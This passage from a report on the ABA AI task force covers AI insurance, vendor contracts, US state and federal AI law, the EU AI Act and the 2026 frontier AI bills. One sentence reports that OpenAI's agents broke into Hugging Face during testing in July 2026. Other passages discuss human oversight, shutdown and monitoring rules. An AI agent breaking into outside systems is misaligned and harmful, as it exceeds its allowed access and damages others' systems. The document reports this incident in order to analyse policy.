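The most specific advice in the Year 1 report concerns the losses that remain after an organization has done its testing. The task force distinguished liability risk, in which a company injures others and has to pay them, from first-party risk, in which the company itself suffers the loss. It then matched types of loss to types of insurance. For the retailer's chatbot, the advice would work roughly as follows:

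| What goes wrong | Insurance the task force recommends | What the retailer should check |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot reveals customers' addresses | Cyber insurance that expressly covers data leaks by AI | Whether it covers a leak from the vendor's systems |
| It reveals data about employees or job applicants | Employment practices liability insurance may also respond | Whether the policy excludes privacy claims |
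| A criminal uses AI-written messages to divert refunds | Crime or fraud insurance | Whether it pays when the criminal deceived a bot and not an employee |
| The chatbot reproduces a rival's copyrighted manual | Technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers failures in technology services | Whether a retailer qualifies for it |
| Bad advice leads a customer to damage a kitchen | Product liability insurance | Whether it needs other cover, since the task force suggests this for AI providers |
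| The model performs worse than promised | A performance guarantee, such as Munich Re's aiSure | Which measure of performance triggers payment |

One incident can fall under several insurance policies, so the task force advised companies to look at their coverage as a whole. According to *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), AI deployments are likely to trigger four sources of liability in different circumstances, including product liability and *respondeat superior*.

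The task force named regulatory and compliance risks among those for which insurers were developing products, but it recommended no policy for them, so its list would not help the retailer if a regulator fined it over the chatbot. Insurers have become more cautious since 2024. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A company may therefore be wrong to assume that its ordinary policy covers a chatbot, and the task force's advice to seek express cover for AI in cyber policies now looks sensible for other policies too.

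Contracts can move some of the loss to the vendor. The task force recommended indemnity clauses, in which the vendor promises to cover certain losses of the organization, and clauses that require the vendor to buy insurance. It noted that the industry calls this arrangement "other people's insurance." The insurance matters because an indemnity from a small vendor is worth little if the vendor cannot pay.

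Vendors commonly limit what they will pay. If the retailer's contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or $40,000, and a leak costs $200,000, the retailer and its own insurers must cover the other $160,000. The retailer may have little power to negotiate a higher cap with a large AI company. It should also ask for terms that help limit the damage from a leak. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, advises that contracts for generative AI should require prompt notice of data breaches and state what the provider must do in response to incidents.

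### Data, staff and lawyers in the Year 2 report

By its second report, the task force treated governance as ongoing work inside organizations. LawNext reports that the task force drew on NIST's framework and others to call for strategies on data quality, transparency, accountability and human oversight throughout an AI system's life.

The advice on data quality goes beyond the first report, which mostly discussed the data developers had collected. Law360 reports a warning that law firms connecting AI to their document systems may discover a mess, including old and obsolete files that they "would be better off excluding." The retailer could have the same problem. If its files still contain a 2022 refund policy, even a flawless model could quote it to customers. The vendor could not have prevented this, and an indemnity for defects in the model would probably not cover it.

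Oversight also depends on staffing. According to Law360, the task force expected some firms to struggle, at least in the short term, to find enough staff with the skills and time to work with AI. Smaller firms that cannot afford professional tools may use consumer versions with weaker protection for confidential information. Joe Stephens pointed out in Bloomberg Government that state bars could make the cost problem worse by requiring security standards that many lawyers cannot afford to meet.

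The task force saw governance as a central responsibility for lawyers. Stephen Wu, one of its advisors, wrote that lawyers would help by promoting compliance, managing legal risks and "preserving the rule of law in the development, use, and behavior of AI systems." In the retailer's case, lawyers are well placed to negotiate the indemnity, read the insurance exclusions and decide what to record in case of a lawsuit. They may not be the right people to design the 500 test questions, so they would need to work with engineers and customer service staff.

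The task force worried about hallucination and privacy but considered both manageable because they are known, unlike problems that may emerge later. In the chatbot example, the retailer could test for false refunds because it had thought of them, and an insurer could price a leak because companies have suffered leaks before. Neither method works well for a failure nobody has imagined, although monitoring and the ability to switch a system off may still limit the damage. Several contributors to the report also warned that sudden progress toward human-level or superhuman AI could have catastrophic results if governance fell behind.

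An organization could act on the task force's insurance and contract advice without reading anything else, as long as it checked for changes in the market since 2024. For most other tasks, it would have to use NIST's guidance. The Year 1 report does not explain how to build an inventory, test a system or respond to an incident, and the press accounts of the Year 2 report describe subjects to address but few steps to take. NIST supplies many of those steps, but it advises each company to set its own tolerance for risk, so the retailer still has to decide whether ten false promises a month are too many.

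## What the task force said about American and European AI law

The task force's Year 1 report describes American and European AI law as of August 2024 in about three pages. It lists executive orders, statutes and pending bills without ranking them or recommending them as models. Governments have since revoked, renamed, postponed, amended or vetoed most of the main items on the list.

### Federal policy

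The survey begins with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. According to the task force, the order called for standardized evaluations of AI systems, testing after deployment, and support for innovation, jobs and civil rights. The Secretary of Commerce had most of the responsibility for carrying it out. The survey omits the order's most concrete demand on companies, that developers training models with more than 10^26 computing operations report their safety tests to the government.

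President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which led to the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The federal government has since become interested in testing again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes required approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach to advanced models. It also reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given the companies building the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

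The task force described the US AI Safety Institute as a body within NIST that studied and addressed AI risks. The institute continued to operate after the order that set its first priorities ended. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and members of Congress now want to give it more work. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors.

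The task force also cited an April 2023 statement by the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The agencies said their enforcement powers apply to automated systems and pledged to use them against discrimination. The statement created no new law, so its effect depended on the agencies' willingness to bring cases. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to disparate impact claims, the kind that the women rejected by the biased résumé tool would have. The order did not change federal employment law, so the women could still sue the employer, but they could expect less help from the government.

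Mary Smith, the ABA's president, wrote in 2024 that the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI. It still has none.

### Colorado, Utah and a footnote on California

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was the first state law to put broad duties on both developers and deployers of high-risk AI. It defines a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision," such as whether to hire someone. Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The vendor of the résumé tool would therefore have its own duty under the act, though it is doubtful that it has one under the accountability guideline in Resolution 604. The act as passed offers a defense to a company that finds and fixes a violation while following the voluntary NIST framework or a similar one.

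The task force expected Colorado's AI act to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026, which gave lawmakers another regular session to rewrite it. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump criticized the act and directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A company should check the current Colorado statute, including its start date, before relying on the Year 1 report's summary.

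Utah's law has changed less. It limits companies' ability to blame generative AI and requires some of them to disclose that they use it. In 2025 the Utah legislature narrowed the disclosure duties, kept the limit on blaming AI and extended the law to July 2027. The limit removes an excuse but doesn't create a new kind of liability. If a shop's chatbot gives a customer false information about a warranty, Utah still has to prove that this broke consumer protection law, but the shop cannot defend itself by blaming the chatbot.

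California's SB 1047 appears only in a footnote, as one of several pending state bills. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut their models down, which is close to Resolution 604's guideline on human control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing among other things that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

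A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not require a shutdown capability. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. The bill in the footnote failed, but its approach of regulating the developers of the most powerful models has spread further than the task force's survey suggested it would.

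### The EU AI Act

The task force wrote one paragraph on the European Union's AI Act, covering two groups of duties. First, developers of high-risk systems must reduce risks, use high-quality data, document their systems and provide for meaningful human oversight. Second, people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or an emotion recognition system, and AI-generated content must carry a label. The task force said developers must notify people, but for emotion recognition the act puts that duty on deployers. An employer that bought such a system could therefore wrongly think the duty was not its own.

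The summary leaves out the practices that the act bans, including some forms of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. It also leaves out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Parliament's December 2023 press release, which the task force cited, described both the bans and the rules for general-purpose models.

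In 2026 the EU amended the act to postpone the high-risk duties. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Part of the act | In the Year 1 summary? | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | No | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | No | August 2, 2025 |
| Chatbot notices and labels for AI content | Yes | August 2, 2026, with extra time for some older systems |
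| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Yes | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| High-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules | Yes | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

The parts of the act that the task force left out were therefore the first to apply, and the high-risk duties it described most fully have not yet begun. This timing matters to American lawyers because the act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. A client that sold the résumé tool there would have until December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties, but the AI laboratory that supplied the tool's language model could already have duties.

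### Regulation and advanced AI in the Year 2 report

Federal policy had changed by December 2025, and the Year 2 report mentions that the White House's AI Action Plan encourages federal agencies to use AI more. The plan also recommended that agencies consider a state's regulatory climate when they award AI-related funding, so it was relevant to state laws like Colorado's.

The other rules LawNext mentions mostly apply to the legal profession. The ABA issued Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics opinion on generative AI, in July 2024. Dozens of states and courts have since published opinions, policies or rules, and the Year 2 report lists many of them.

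Toward the end of the report, the task force urged lawyers not to let the immediate work of adopting AI distract them from the effects of much more powerful systems. Some contributors warned that sudden advances toward human-level or superhuman AI could leave legal institutions unprepared. LawNext does not mention any statute, agency or test that they proposed.

Their warning is hard to reconcile with the task force's expectation that courts would settle many liability questions. Courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, and a judgment may come years later. The threat of damages can make companies more careful, but it only weakly deters them from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than they could pay.

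Events in 2026 made the warning look less speculative. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The same month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

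### What the ABA has asked of Congress

The ABA has lobbied on a much narrower range of AI issues than the task force covered, mainly digital replicas, which are AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. The No Fakes Act would make people and companies liable for distributing a replica that they know the person depicted did not authorize. The bill was before the House and Senate Judiciary Committees in early 2026, when the ABA's Governmental Affairs Office described it in the ABA Journal.

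The task force's "crash course" for Congress covered generative AI, data privacy, security risks and the effects on the legal system. The Governmental Affairs Office wrote that the ABA's experts also learn which AI issues concern federal policymakers from such briefings, and that the association uses what they learn to develop its own policy.

The ABA appears to have taken no general position on federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The dispute was well under way before the task force finished. The ACLU reports that in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That November, 36 state attorneys general urged congressional leaders to reject a similar ban, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025).

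The Governmental Affairs Office's survey of its AI work mentions no comparable ABA statement. AI preemption is also not among the subjects listed in the ABA Journal's *House of Delegates adopts nearly 30 policies on wide-ranging legal issues* (2026), which covers the February meeting. Both accounts predate the House's August 2026 meeting, so they do not rule out a later policy.

Two existing ABA positions are relevant to preemption but do not settle it. The ABA supports the No Fakes Act, which would override future state laws on digital replicas. Resolution 604 addresses both Congress and state legislatures, which suggests that its sponsors expected both to act, but it does not specify which should prevail if they disagree. An ABA lobbyist could cite the resolution to support a bill's rules on human oversight, but would probably need a new policy to take a side on preemption.

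### The frontier bills and Resolution 604

By early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. The ABA does not appear to have endorsed or opposed any of them. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced with Republican Jay Obernolte in July. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

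None would override stronger state laws, a recent change. Obernolte and Trahan's July bill set uniform national standards, which one supporter, Representative Scott Peters, contrasted with a "fifty-state patch[work]" in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that state laws would lose force immediately, while the private auditing market meant to oversee companies would take years to set up. This was a strong objection, because the companies might have had no supervision in the meantime.

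In a September letter, ARI, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards that would let states go further (ARI, 2026). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors take the same view. Rep. Sara Jacobs described their proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

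The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Resolution 604 on human control. Under the bill, CAISI could require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Resolution 604 calls for human control but leaves each company to decide how much is enough, whereas the bill would let the government decide.

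The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would give people control over the release, which is different from supervising a system while it runs. The July incident happened during OpenAI's own testing, so an approval rule that applied only at release would have come too late. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed this gap by allowing the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

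A bill could differ most from the ABA's position in how it handles accountability. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the final text gave careful companies no defense, it would be stricter than Resolution 604, which excuses companies that took reasonable measures. A different Senate draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), included a duty of care for AI companies. This is closer to the resolution because a duty of care normally requires only reasonable conduct, but the draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

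The bills go further than the resolution on record-keeping. Resolution 604 asks developers to document their decisions, while the SAFE AI Act would also make frontier companies report incidents. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July FRONTIER Act combined incident reports with independent audits and model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits.

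The bills differ on who should check the companies' work. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the other two rely on independent verification organizations. An auditor that earns its income from AI companies may hesitate to fail them. The July FRONTIER Act addressed this by requiring an annual report to Congress on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry.

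All three bills cover a much narrower group than Resolution 604. They concern the developers of the most advanced models, while the resolution also covers ordinary users of AI, such as hospitals and employers. For those users, the Colorado act and the EU's high-risk rules are closer to what the ABA asked for in 2023.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, companies would not face most of its requirements until the middle of 2028.
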